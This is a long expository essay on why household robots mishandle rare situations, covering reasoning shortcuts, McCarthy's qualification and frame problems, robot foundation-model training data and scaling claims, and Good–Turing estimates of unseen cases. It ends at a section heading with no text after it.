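Suppose a kitchen robot must leave a dish alone if somebody has just glued it or put something in it, and its makers train it only on the decisions "wash" and "leave". A network that swaps "glued" and "occupied" everywhere still makes the right decision every time. A dish can be neither glued nor occupied, only glued, only occupied, or both. The network has to recognise "neither", the only case that leads to "wash", but it can label each of the other three cases as any of those three. That gives 27 ways to label the cases, 26 of them wrong, and all with a perfect training score.

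The mistake becomes apparent when the rules change. After the accident with the hearing aid, the makers might add a rule that the robot should empty an occupied dish and then wash it. A robot with swapped concepts would now try to empty the freshly glued bowl and put it in the dishwasher. Marconato and colleagues describe a more dangerous example. A car learns to stop for pedestrians and red lights but confuses the two. When the same software is used in an ambulance, with a new rule that lets it cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance drives on when there are people in the road.

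They also prove that if different combinations of concepts give the same answer under the rules, and the network is flexible enough to learn any reading of an image, then even unlimited examples of correct answers can't guarantee that it learns the right concepts. The obvious remedy is to label the concepts directly, but this is expensive. Training on several tasks with different rules can also help, because a wrong reading has to satisfy all of them. Finding effective remedies that need little extra labelling is still an open problem.

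Researchers have found shortcuts in many benchmarks, but Marconato and colleagues say it is hard to gauge how common they are in real applications. They also point out that shortcuts do no harm where only the final answer matters. That would cover a robot whose rules never changed, but not one whose makers add a rule after each accident. Duggan and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi experiment avoided the issue because a person specified the starting arrangement.

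### Preconditions without end

Even if the labels are right and the planner checks that the mug is empty before washing it, that check doesn't protect the freshly glued bowl. The planner might have a symbol for glue, but somebody has to connect it to washing, and do the same for every other hazard.

The computer scientist John McCarthy called this the qualification problem. His 1980 paper *Circumscription* gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Each condition added to the rule makes it harder to apply, yet anyone can still think of another. Even a complete list would be little use to a robot, which would have to check thousands of conditions before touching a mug.

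McCarthy replied by putting all the obstacles into one general condition. The rule becomes "the robot can wash the mug unless something prevents it", and the program assumes that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. He called this assumption circumscription. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more are added. With circumscription, the program concludes that the robot can wash the mug as long as its facts imply no obstacle, and withdraws that conclusion once they include the hearing aid. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic.

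McCarthy illustrates circumscription with a puzzle about ferrying six people across a river in a small boat. A listener suggests using a bridge, since nobody said there wasn't one, then a helicopter, and then objects that the boat may leak. Circumscription rules out all three because neither the puzzle nor common knowledge implies them.

That inference is legitimate in a puzzle, but McCarthy writes that in life it is only a conjecture, and whether it is correct depends on whether the program took all the relevant facts into account. Circumscription therefore lets a robot act without an endless checklist, but it doesn't guarantee that the action is right. A robot that has not noticed the hearing aid will conclude that nothing prevents the wash. McCarthy mentions that a more cautious program could look for more facts before carrying out its plan, and some recent planners do something similar.

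### What an action leaves unchanged

*The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* traces the frame problem to a 1969 paper by McCarthy and Patrick Hayes. In one of their examples, a person looks up a telephone number and then dials it. To prove that this will work, a program needs a statement that the person still has the telephone after looking up the number. This is obvious to people, but it doesn't follow from a logical description of looking up a number. With *n* actions and *m* facts that can change, someone might have to write up to *m* × *n* statements about what stays the same. For a kitchen robot with 20 actions and 500 facts, that is up to 10,000 statements.

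Operators like the one for the Tower of Hanoi avoid this work through a convention that anything not listed as added or removed stays the same. The lists are complete for the puzzle, but in a kitchen the planner ignores every effect that nobody listed.

Suppose the planner does have the statements "the hearing aid is on the dining table" and "the hearing aid is dry". Loading the rack changes the mug's location, and running the machine makes the dishes clean, but neither operator changes the statements about the hearing aid. After the wash, the planner's description still has a dry hearing aid on the dining table, and a robot told to fetch it would go there.

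A general rule that contents move with their container would correct the location, and another rule could cover water. But an action's indirect effects depend on what else is present, so the list of rules has no obvious end either. Philosophers have asked more broadly how any thinking system finds the few beliefs that an event affects without checking all the rest.

Unlike a program that only reasons, a robot can look at its surroundings. If it updates its description of them from its cameras after every action, it will detect that a glass has tipped over, whether or not an operator predicted it. This keeps old errors from accumulating, but it works only for visible changes and only after they have happened, which would be too late for the hearing aid.

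### Looking again before acting

A planner can also handle doubtful facts by attaching a probability to each one. Wu and Yu (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty*, built such a planner for simulated blocks on a table. A network assigns a confidence to each possible relation in the scene, such as "block 1 is on block 2". If the confidence is below a threshold (about 0.7 worked best), the planner can have the robot look more closely or push an obstacle aside before it commits to a move.

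The system succeeded in 94, 90 and 88 per cent of trials on three stacking tasks, with 50 trials per task. It beat the best competing system, which planned with probabilities but without symbols, by 10 to 14 percentage points. With so few trials, a gap of that size on one task could be luck, but luck is unlikely to explain all three.

The network's descriptions were much less accurate than these results suggest. Wu and Yu rate them with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the network reports false relations or misses true ones. The score was 0.68 overall and only 0.52 for "on", the relation that matters most for stacking. Gathering more information raised the success rate by 4.7 to 10 per cent, so it accounts for only part of the performance. Presumably many of the wrong statements did not affect the plan, like the mislabelled shapes in Chen and colleagues' yes-or-no task.

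This method deals with wrong symbols as long as the network has low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Wu and Yu's guarantee for their planner depends on this condition, and they tested the planner on computer-generated scenes. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the network might be wrong with high confidence, and the planner would then not plan a second look.

The method also works only for questions that the robot's vocabulary can express. A robot with a symbol for "the mug is empty" might be unsure whether it is, look inside and find the hearing aid. Without that symbol, the robot has no probability to compare with the threshold. McCarthy raised a similar objection to probabilities in 1980. He argued that people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they consider bridges or sea monsters, let alone how likely they are. The Edinburgh roboticist Sridharan likewise warns in *Toward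 An Architecture for Robots in the Era of Foundation Models* that probabilities may not be a meaningful model of uncertainty when the space of possible scenarios is unknown.

Sridharan still uses probabilities, but only for part of the reasoning. In an architecture he developed with colleagues, the robot uses non-monotonic logic, in the tradition of McCarthy, to make a coarse plan. For each step of that plan, it selects the relevant part of a more detailed description and reasons about that part with probabilities. Limiting each calculation in this way also eases the frame problem, though somebody still has to supply descriptions from which the program can tell what is relevant.

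### Asking a model for common sense

In the 1980s, the Cyc project set out to give computers common sense by having people write it down as explicit statements. It consumed huge resources, and critics have often called the results unimpressive. Vision-language models can supply common sense with much less effort. A robot could send such a model a picture of the mug and ask whether there is any reason not to wash it. The model's output might well include the hearing aid, wet glue or fresh paint, although nobody had written a rule for any of them.

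This is the most direct reply to the qualification problem, because it replaces a fixed list of preconditions with a question about the case at hand. The planner still needs a way to use the answer. If it has no symbol for the contents of a mug, a warning about them has no effect on the plan. McCarthy's general condition would let the software record that warning, or any other objection, as "something that prevents washing".

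This reply runs into its own version of the annoying listener, because a model asked for objections can nearly always produce one more. Each objection the robot heeds leaves another dish on the table, but if it ignores the unlikely ones, it may ignore the one about the hearing aid. Somebody has to decide how likely an objection must be before the robot heeds it, and tests on ordinary evenings will show the problems caused by too much caution long before they show those caused by too little.

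Common sense also can't settle facts that the picture doesn't show. In *Robots that Learn to Solve Symbolic Novelties with Self-Generated RL Simulations*, Thierauf and Scheutz use a vision-language model to identify the parts of an unfamiliar kitchen. They point out that the model may correctly recognise a hinged door but not be able to tell which way it opens. Sridharan worries more broadly that such models may make arbitrary decisions in truly novel situations, where the robot most needs advice.

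### Inventing an operator after a failure

Thierauf and Scheutz let the robot learn about the door by trying it. They address cases where a robot has no plan because its planning operators don't cover the situation, such as a cabinet that opens in an unexpected way. The robot builds its own simulation of the scene and uses it to work out which new action would help.

The vision-language model first names the objects in view and their rough positions, such as "the microwave is above the sink". The software then assembles a simulation from ready-made parts, including hinges and drawers. If a door might swing left, swing right or pull out, the software makes a separate simulation for each possibility. Ten such doors would give 3^10, or 59,049, simulations.

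The robot then practises in the simulations by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a reward for completing the task. It moves the simulated objects directly, so it learns which event has to happen, such as the door opening, rather than a precise arm movement. Conventional motion software then computes how the arm can cause that event. The robot tries the action on the real door, compares the result with each simulation's prediction and discards the simulations that were wrong. The planner gains a new operator, and if the task still fails, the cycle continues.

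In a demonstration, a robot arm completed its task in a toy kitchen it had no prior knowledge of. The method assumes that the arm can carry out any movement the plan requires, so it doesn't address the slips that caused most of the failures in the Tower of Hanoi. It also needs a 3D model of every basic part. If none of the simulations matches how a cabinet works, real trials can rule them all out without producing the right one.

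Within those limits, the method adds new actions to the planner without a programmer. It also helps with the frame problem, because the robot observes what an action changes and doesn't have to rely on a list of effects. But the robot starts learning only when something blocks its task. In the hearing aid story, it found a plan, every step worked and the mug came out clean, so it had no reason to look for a new operator. Learning by trial is also a poor way to discover that water ruins hearing aids, because the robot would have to ruin one to find out.

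### SAIL-ON and the problem of noticing

A robot that could tell when a situation was unfamiliar could stop or ask for help before causing damage. In February 2019, the US military's research agency DARPA (2019) announced a programme on this problem, the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty, or SAIL-ON. DARPA contrasted games with rigid rules, where AI excelled, with the changing conditions that troops face, such as unfamiliar terrain, shifting weather and an adversary's surprise moves.

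The research began in November 2019 and was due to run until 2023, according to USC Information Sciences Institute's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty?*. The institute and Purdue University received $1.2 million to work with the board game Monopoly. They planned to change the rules after an AI player had learned the normal ones. Other researchers built a version of the video game Angry Birds with unexpected changes.

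*Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* divides the ability that such tests are meant to measure into three parts: detecting that the environment has changed in a way the system was not built for, characterising the change, and adapting to it. The kitchen robot would have to notice that something about the mug is unusual, work out that it contains an object that must stay dry, and take the object out.

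Participants reported significant advances but found novelty really hard to detect and characterise. New activities and interactions caused trouble, as did new kinds of object. This is partly because a system can learn little from familiar examples about very different ones. Characterising a change also raises the problem of the missing symbol again, because the system needs a way to represent what is new.

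False alarms make detection even harder in a home, where most new things are harmless. Suppose the robot handles 40 items an evening and wrongly flags one per cent of them. That is four false alarms every ten evenings. If a real oddity turns up about once in ten evenings, as in the earlier calculation, four out of five alarms are false even if the detector catches every oddity. An owner might soon tell the robot to ignore the alarms.

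Monopoly and Angry Birds are also easier test cases than a kitchen because they have scores. When a player misses a rule change, its score will often drop, and it can start to adapt. The kitchen robot's score, the number of clean dishes, would have been perfect on the evening it destroyed the hearing aid. Researchers also designed the changes in these games themselves, so success there supports at most the coping claim.

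## How robots learn from physical experience, and what the data has bought

A VLA doesn't need a list of preconditions or a symbol for the contents of a mug, but it does depend on what its training recordings cover and how well the learned behaviour carries over to places and objects not in those recordings.

Google set the pattern for VLAs in July 2023 with RT-2, a model that had learned from images and text on the web before it learned to move a robot. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers told the robot to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift. The robot carried the can towards her photograph, although she had never appeared in the robot data. A network can learn what Taylor Swift looks like from the web, but developers need records of physical action to teach it how to grip a can.

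### What each kind of recording leaves out

In teleoperation, a computer stores the camera images and the exact position of every robot joint, so the network can learn which movements go with which images. Ken Goldberg complains in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that eight hours of teleoperation yield just eight hours of data. The operators also feel no forces, have a poor view and must cope with delays. As a result, they move more slowly and less fluidly than people do with their own hands, according to Generalist, a company that trains robot models.

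Generalist gets its data mainly from people who wear inexpensive recording devices while they work. They can move at their normal speed in their own homes and workplaces, without a robot present. But the recordings contain nothing about the robot's weight, reach or motors, so the robot has to learn about these separately.

Ordinary video is far more plentiful. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, according to Goldberg's *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025). Many videos show people handling objects, but software can't recover the precise 3D movements of their fingers from a flat image.

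Simulation can produce data without people or robots, and it works well for robots that walk, fly or do backflips. It is much less reliable for handling objects, where tiny errors in simulating friction or bending matter. Goldberg gives the example of a glass of water, which a robot may drop because of an error of less than a millimetre. A simulation also contains only what programmers put into it or the software happens to generate, so it may never include a mug with a hearing aid inside.

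Data from the robot's own attempts most closely matches the conditions in which it will be used. It shows what this particular body can do, which mistakes the robot makes and what happens next. However, the robot mostly tries things it already tends to do, and people usually have to judge the results and put everything back for the next attempt.

### From imitation to practice

Developers usually pretrain the network on a large and varied collection of recordings, from which it learns to predict the next movement. They then fine-tune it on demonstrations of one task. A network that only imitates can at best match the people it learns from, and it sees few examples of its own typical mistakes. Reinforcement learning lets the network practise as well as imitate.

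*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes Recap, Physical Intelligence's method for training robots on their own experience. The company first pretrains a VLA on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and fine-tunes it for a task such as folding laundry. The robot then makes several hundred attempts. In some of them, an expert watches and takes over by teleoperation when something goes wrong. Human raters mark each attempt as a success or a failure.

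A second network, called the value function, learns from these attempts to predict how they will turn out. Each time step costs the robot one point, and a failed attempt costs it a large number of extra points at the end. The value function, V, estimates the total still to come. The software uses it to calculate the advantage of a short stretch of movement:

advantage = points during the stretch + V afterwards − V before

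Suppose V is −1,000 when the robot picks up a shirt, meaning about 1,000 steps are expected to remain, or 20 seconds at 50 steps a second. Fifty steps later the shirt is lying unusually flat, and V is −900. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the forecast. If it had dropped the shirt and V had fallen to −1,200, the advantage would have been −250.

The software labels a movement "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold for the task, and "negative" otherwise. It always labels the expert's corrections "positive". The VLA then trains on all the data, with the label as part of its input. When the robot later does the task, the software always supplies the label "positive", which steers the network towards movements like those labelled positive in training. The company can repeat this cycle several times.

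On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, this practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot succeeded in at least 90 per cent of attempts on every task except varied laundry. In box assembly, most of the remaining failures were attempts that ran out of time.

Amin and colleagues also tried to remove one specific failure. They laid an orange T-shirt on the table in a position from which the robot often folded it incorrectly, with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 practice attempts each, with no human corrections, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97 per cent of the time. Practice can nearly eliminate a known failure. But 1,200 attempts is a lot for one fault with one shirt in one starting position, and a developer who had to fix every fault this way would need practice on one fault to fix many others too.

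The method also depends on raters recognising failures. Raters who checked only for clean mugs would have marked the evening with the hearing aid as a success, and training would then have made the robot more likely to repeat what it did.

### What the scaling law predicts

Companies invest in huge collections of data partly because they expect a predictable return. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, gives a formula for it:

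L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the size of the pretraining dataset, counted in action trajectories (recorded sequences of movement). L is the fine-tuned model's error in predicting the next action on a given task, measured on recordings kept out of its training. D_c and α are constants that the company fits to its measurements. D_c is the dataset size at which the formula gives an error of 1, and α determines how quickly the error falls as D grows. Halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data, which is four times as much if α is 0.5 and about 1,000 times as much if α is 0.1.

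Generalist had 270,000 hours of recordings at the time. It pretrained models on different amounts of this data and fine-tuned each model on 16 sets of tasks, from building with Lego to packing fast food. More pretraining data reduced the error on all 16. Models with a billion weights soon stopped improving, while those with six or seven billion benefited from more of the data.

The formula predicts L, which is how far the model's next movement will be from the one a person made in the recording. It doesn't predict how often a robot will fail, because every moment in the recording follows from a person's movements. A working robot has to continue from its own movements, and L doesn't include the errors that build up as it does so.

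L is also an average. If one recorded moment in 100,000 involves an object hidden in a mug, a model that gets all of those moments wrong can have almost the same error as one that gets them right. The curve could fall smoothly for years while the robot made no progress with hidden objects.

Generalist separately measured success on real robots in blind comparisons and found that it also rose with more pretraining. The best models, which reached success rates of up to 99 per cent in certain cases, had also trained on more than 550 hours of data for the tasks themselves.

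### What half a million hours bought

GEN-1, which Generalist announced in April 2026, needs much less data for each task. The company pretrained it on more than half a million hours of people's activities, recorded with wearable devices, and used no robot data at this stage. About one hour of robot data was then enough to adapt it to both a task and the robot's body. Generalist gives average success rates of 19 per cent for a model without pretraining, 64 per cent for GEN-0 and 99 per cent for GEN-1. These averages match the three tasks for which it published separate figures:

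| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The 45-point gain from no pretraining to GEN-0 is the clearest evidence that the data helped, because it compares pretrained and unpretrained versions of the same model. The further 35-point gain from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to attribute to data. GEN-1 had more data and computing power, but Generalist also credits better algorithms, reinforcement learning, human guidance and improvements to the software that runs the model.

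GEN-1 also folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models, and can work faster than the people who demonstrated the task. When a washer slipped in its grip, the robot sometimes put the washer down and picked it up again, and sometimes used its other hand. Generalist reports that such recoveries went well beyond the training data, but acknowledges that improvisation can be a liability.

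The company selected these tasks and says that others it has tried do not reach 99 per cent. In one demonstration the robot packed blocks 1,800 times in a row without help. By the earlier calculation, this supports a failure rate below about one in 600 for that task at that workstation. Figure's robot completed 56 per cent of its trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. The two results are not directly comparable because the robots, tasks and criteria differ, but working at a known workstation with known objects avoids many of the difficulties of a home.

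### New bodies, appliances and tasks

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), also announced in April, describes a model intended to apply its skills in situations that its training data did not contain. The training recordings come with notes on speed and quality, so the model can learn from poor attempts without learning to perform as poorly. The data includes attempts that the company collected with Recap. The single model folds laundry, makes espresso and builds boxes about as well as the specialised models that Recap produced for each task.

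Physical Intelligence had recorded laundry folding on a small two-armed robot, but never on a pair of heavy UR5e industrial arms. Its π0.7 model still folded T-shirts with the industrial arms, succeeding 80 per cent of the time according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The company's expert operators did about as well when they first tried the task with the same arms. Changing the robot's body is a large distribution shift, so this is strong evidence that training on many robots can produce a skill that doesn't depend on one of them.

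The result with an air fryer was more mixed. When told to load a sweet potato into the air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. After several of these sessions, the company trained a separate component to generate the spoken steps, and the robot could then do the task without a person's help. A correct sequence of commands had not helped an older VLA in Duggan and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi experiment. π0.7 had trained on much more varied instructions, which probably explains why step-by-step instructions helped it.

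It is hard to say how new the air fryer was to the model. Physical Intelligence searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with material from DROID, an open robot dataset. The company considers these quite different from the test. The Decoder disagrees, because in the DROID video a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato.

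This dispute matters for predicting what the robot will do next, though it hardly matters to a buyer who only wants the potato cooked. If its developers have trouble establishing how closely the training data resembled a task, they will also have trouble saying in advance which unfamiliar appliances the robot can handle.

By August 2026, robots could attempt some tasks after a single demonstration. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59 per cent on ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. The model received one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds as part of its input, with no change to its weights. When the company fine-tuned the model with ten weight updates, using five minutes of data per task, the average rose to 83 per cent. Skills learned from one demonstration are still more brittle than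 those learned through fine-tuning.

One of GEN-1.5's improvisations resembles the problem with the mug. Generalist had briefly trained the model to put a block into a bowl. When the developers covered the bowl with paper, the robot removed the paper, put the block in and sometimes put the paper back. As far as Generalist knows, the training data contained nothing like this. Unlike the hearing aid, however, the paper was in the way of the task.

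Other developers are extending learned control to more of the body and to more precise work. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind model for controlling robots from the feet to the fingertips. *Flex-π* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to predict the robot's movements and how the scene will look, including its 3D shape. Yan, Liu and colleagues report up to two to six times the performance of the strongest competing models on precise two-armed tasks, in familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

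### At work, with people standing by

Robots running such models already do paid work, with people ready to help. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two customers. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and remote specialists intervene when needed to make the result presentable. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's own recordings to the pretraining data, interventions per load fell by 50 per cent and repeated missed grasps by 42 per cent.

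Ultra's robots pack customers' orders in warehouses, and one worked a full shift with 96.4 per cent autonomy. If this is a share of time, people would have controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

The laundry result is good evidence that recordings from a job improve a robot's performance on that job. Some of the situations that used to be new to the robot are now in its training data. But Weave doesn't state how many loads it compared, and the result doesn't show how much the same recordings would help in somebody else's laundry room.

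By October, more companies were following the same routine. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers demonstrate a task, train a model, watch where the robot fails and use those failures to choose what to record next. Problems included a garment that was inside out and an ingredient that would not stay in a scoop. The routine deals with such surprises only after they have happened. Most of the robots also depended on models running on remote computers, so some customers had trouble with their network connections, which more recordings would not fix.

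Outsiders remain cautious about the companies' demonstrations. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* recommends viewing them very skeptically and says robot AI's abilities are still very limited. Independent researchers have mostly had to test older models with public weights, such as π0.5. That may change, since Physical Intelligence and Generalist both opened waitlists for their best models on 13 October, according to Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal*.

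In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) built 28 simulated tasks, including hammering a nail, plugging in a charger and lifting a pot with two arms. They then altered the conditions in 19 ways, changing colours, lighting and object sizes, moving the camera, adding distracting objects and rewording the instructions. One test combined all the changes. They ran 200 trials of each task under each change, so each success rate has a margin of error of at most about seven percentage points.

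The researchers tested π0.5 and ACT, an imitation-learning method without a VLA's broad pretraining. Both succeeded less often when conditions changed, and trials on real robots showed similar trends. π0.5 handled visual changes better than ACT, as expected from its pretraining on varied images. Changes to the instructions barely affected ACT, but this is probably not a strength. One of those tests gives the robot the instruction for a different task, and a robot that continues with the original task is ignoring the instruction.

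Morgan and colleagues think a VLA learns vision and language from vast amounts of web data, but still learns movement from much less robot data. It can therefore recognise a new object correctly but fumble it. Newer models may have narrowed this gap, but the benchmark is also easier than a home, because its designers could list every change in advance.

### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

In August 2025, Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperation dataset reported at that point held about one year of data, and companies had taken a little under a year to collect it. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of robot data would take about 100,000 years.

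Generalist's half a million hours amount to about 57 years. At the 10,000 new hours a week that the company reported in November 2025, a collection of 100,000 years would take about 1,700 years to build. If the collection doubled every year instead, reaching that size would take about eleven years. So far the weekly rate looks steady, since the company added some 230,000 hours between November and April, or roughly 10,000 a week.

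GEN-1 is a more serious problem for Goldberg's argument than the speed of data collection. He assumed that useful training data must combine video with a robot's motion commands, and he didn't consider recordings from wearable devices. GEN-1 was pretrained without robot commands, yet an hour of robot data was enough for each of several tasks. The amount of text used to train a language model is therefore a poor guide to how much data a robot needs for a particular job.

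But Goldberg was writing about general-purpose robots, and GEN-1 reaches 99 per cent only on tasks it has been specifically trained for. Nobody knows how much data a robot would need to enter any kitchen and do whatever the owner asks. Goldberg suspects it would need more than a language model does, because physical skills are more complex.

Goldberg proposes to close the gap by putting robots to work sooner, using what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. Engineers divide the problem into modules based on geometry and physics, which they can test and repair one at a time. His company, Ambi Robotics, combines such modules with learning in machines that sort packages. The machines collected 22 years' worth of data in four years, and people help a few times an hour when one drops a package. At Weave and Ultra, remote staff do a similar job for robots controlled by a VLA. Goldberg expects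 purely learned systems to win eventually, so he disagrees with their developers mainly about how long that will take.

### Brooks and the missing sense of touch

Rodney Brooks objects to the kind of data that companies collect as well as the amount. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he describes a laboratory video from Sweden in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In a second video, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. Each fingertip has about 1,000 receptors for light touch, and a video of a hand contains none of their signals. Teleoperation adds at most a crude version of these signals.

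Brooks doesn't think a larger collection would make up for this. He argues that learning worked so well for speech, images and text because engineers had already found ways to record and transmit what people need to understand them. The telephone, for example, preserves the important parts of speech. Engineers have no such tradition for touch, and developers don't yet know which parts of it a recording would have to preserve.

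The laundry results are weak evidence against Brooks's argument, because he agrees with a colleague that folding towels and T-shirts takes little force and that an accuracy of one to three centimetres is enough. GEN-1's work with phones is better evidence, because putting a phone into a case takes precision and the robot succeeded 99 per cent of the time. GEN-1.5 can also open jars and zippers, though less reliably. These results suggest that robots can learn more without a human-like sense of touch than Brooks's argument implies. They don't show that robots can match the range of tasks human hands can do, which he says humanoid makers are promising.

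Generalist's recording method may also get around part of the objection. Some of its demonstrators use hand-held grippers that let them feel resistance and adjust their movements to match, so touch influences the recorded movements even if no sensor stores it. A robot that copies these movements benefits indirectly from the person's sense of touch, at least as long as the objects it handles behave in the same way.

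Recordings that contain only images and movements cannot teach a robot to react to an unusual sensation when the movement looks normal. For example, a person who picks up a mug may feel something sliding around inside, but the recordings would not capture that feeling.

### Levine's case for real robot data

Sergey Levine, who helped to develop Recap at Physical Intelligence, believes in learning at scale, but told The Peterman Post that one has to scale the right thing. His essay *Sporks of AGI* argues that simulations, videos of people and hand-held grippers can supplement data from real robots but cannot replace it. These substitutes help as long as the network processes them in the same way as real robot data. More capable networks are better at distinguishing the two, so less of what they learn from the substitutes carries over to real robots. Developers can limit the network's ability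 to distinguish the two, but this also makes it less capable.

One reader of the essay objected that tennis players learn a great deal from drills before they face strong opponents, so the interesting question is how much real experience a robot needs. For simple tasks, GEN-1 needed about an hour. That is surprisingly little if Levine is right about substitutes, but it is compatible with his main claim, because GEN-1 did need that hour, and Generalist also credits some of its performance to learning from experience.

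Levine also argues that robots will improve by working. Once they are competent enough to be useful, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, they can collect experience on the job and learn from it. The date he cares about is when this cycle starts. He said on the podcast Automated that a robot learns best from tasks just beyond its current ability. The best evidence for the cycle so far comes from Weave's laundromat, where recordings from the job halved the number of interventions.

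Levine acknowledges that developers can start deploying robots and improving them with the data they collect sooner if they give the robots a narrower job. The data is then narrower too. Goldberg points out that thousands of industrial robots already work around the clock, but most of them repeat the same welding or painting task, so a general-purpose robot would learn very little from their recordings.

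## Why rare situations remain after long data collection

A robot that works in many homes will record more unusual situations than a welding robot does, but it won't necessarily record nearly all of them soon. How much it has yet to record depends on the amount of data and on how quickly frequency falls from one rare situation to the next rarest.

### The share of encounters that are new

Suppose each encounter belongs to some kind, such as "mug with a spoon in it", and kind *j* turns up with probability p_j every time, whatever came before. The chance that the next encounter is of kind *j*, and that none of the *n* earlier ones was, is p_j(1 − p_j)^n. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected share of encounters that are of a kind never seen before:

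U(n) = Σ p_j (1 − p_j)^n

*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) calls this share the missing mass. Biologists need it to estimate how many animals belong to species they have not yet caught, and linguists need it to estimate how often a text will contain a word they have not yet seen.

Rarity alone doesn't keep the unseen share high. Among the thousand kinds of oddity that each turn up once in 10,000 evenings, the robot at first meets a new one about once in ten evenings. That rate has hardly changed after a year in one home. But 10,000 robots that pool their recordings collect 100,000 evenings in ten days. By then, a new kind would turn up about once in 220,000 evenings.

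Long data collection runs into trouble when there is always a rarer kind of situation. A common model for this is a power law, in which the kind with rank *j* (the most frequent has rank 1) has probability C/j^a, where C is a constant. The exponent *a* must be above 1 for the probabilities to add up to 1. The closer *a* is to 1, the more of the total probability lies in the rare kinds.

After *n* encounters, kinds much more frequent than 1/n have almost certainly appeared, and kinds much rarer than that have almost certainly not. The boundary is at the rank *r* where C/r^a = 1/n. The unseen share is then roughly the total probability of everything beyond *r*:

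```
r     =  (C·n)^(1/a)
U(n)  ≈  sum of C/j^a for all j > r
      ≈  C · r^(1−a) / (a − 1)
      ∝  n^(−(1 − 1/a))
```

A theorem by Samuel Karlin, which Ben-Hamou and colleagues restate, confirms this exponent and gives the constant. The table uses the theorem for two values of *a*.

| | a = 2 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen share after 10,000 encounters | 0.7% | 24% |
| Unseen share after 1,000,000 encounters | 0.07% | 11% |
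| Data needed to halve the share | 4 times as much | 64 times as much |
| Data needed to cut it to a tenth | 100 times as much | 1,000,000 times as much |

Collecting data is a reasonable plan if *a* = 2, but close to hopeless as the only plan if *a* = 1.2. Generalist's collection grew from 270,000 to about 500,000 hours between GEN-0 and GEN-1. If the new recordings were as varied as the old ones, that growth would have cut the unseen share by about a quarter with *a* = 2 and about a tenth with *a* = 1.2. The right exponent for kitchens is unknown, but a developer with a good log could estimate it.

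### Estimating what the log has missed

I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate the chance that the next encounter will be of a kind not yet in the log, and Good published it in 1953. The estimate is the number of kinds that occur exactly once in the log, divided by the total number of encounters.

This works because if we remove one encounter at random from a log of *n* + 1, its kind is missing from the other *n* only if that kind occurred only once in the log. So the share of one-off encounters in the log equals, on average, the unseen share after *n* encounters.

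Suppose a log of 10,000 encounters contains 140 kinds, 70 of which occur once. The estimated share of encounters that belong to kinds not yet in the log is 70/10,000, or 0.7 per cent. Under a power law, the fraction of kinds that occur once is an estimate of 1/*a*, which here gives *a* = 2. A formula from Ben-Hamou and colleagues predicts that doubling the log would reveal about 58 more kinds. A company could use this formula to estimate how many new kinds another year of recording would reveal, before deciding whether to pay for it.

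*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's mean squared error at a little over 0.6/n in the least favourable case, where n is the number of encounters. For 10,000 encounters, that is a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points. This hardly matters if the unseen share is 24 per cent, but it is too large to distinguish 0.1 per cent from 0.01 per cent.

No method can estimate the unseen share to within a small percentage of its true value for every possible distribution, as Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*. They construct pairs of distributions that can produce identical logs even though the unseen share is 40 per cent larger in one than in the other. The Good–Turing estimate does work for power laws, so it is most reliable when a great deal remains unseen. It is least reliable when almost nothing does, which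 is what a developer would like to show.

A more practical difficulty is that somebody has to sort encounters into kinds. If the software logs the evening with the hearing aid as "mug on table", it adds one more example of the most common kind, and the estimate falls slightly. Finer sorting raises the estimate, which reaches 100 per cent if every evening counts as its own kind. The sorting should separate situations in which the robot ought to act differently, but the makers may not know which those are until something goes wrong.

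### What a run without failures can show

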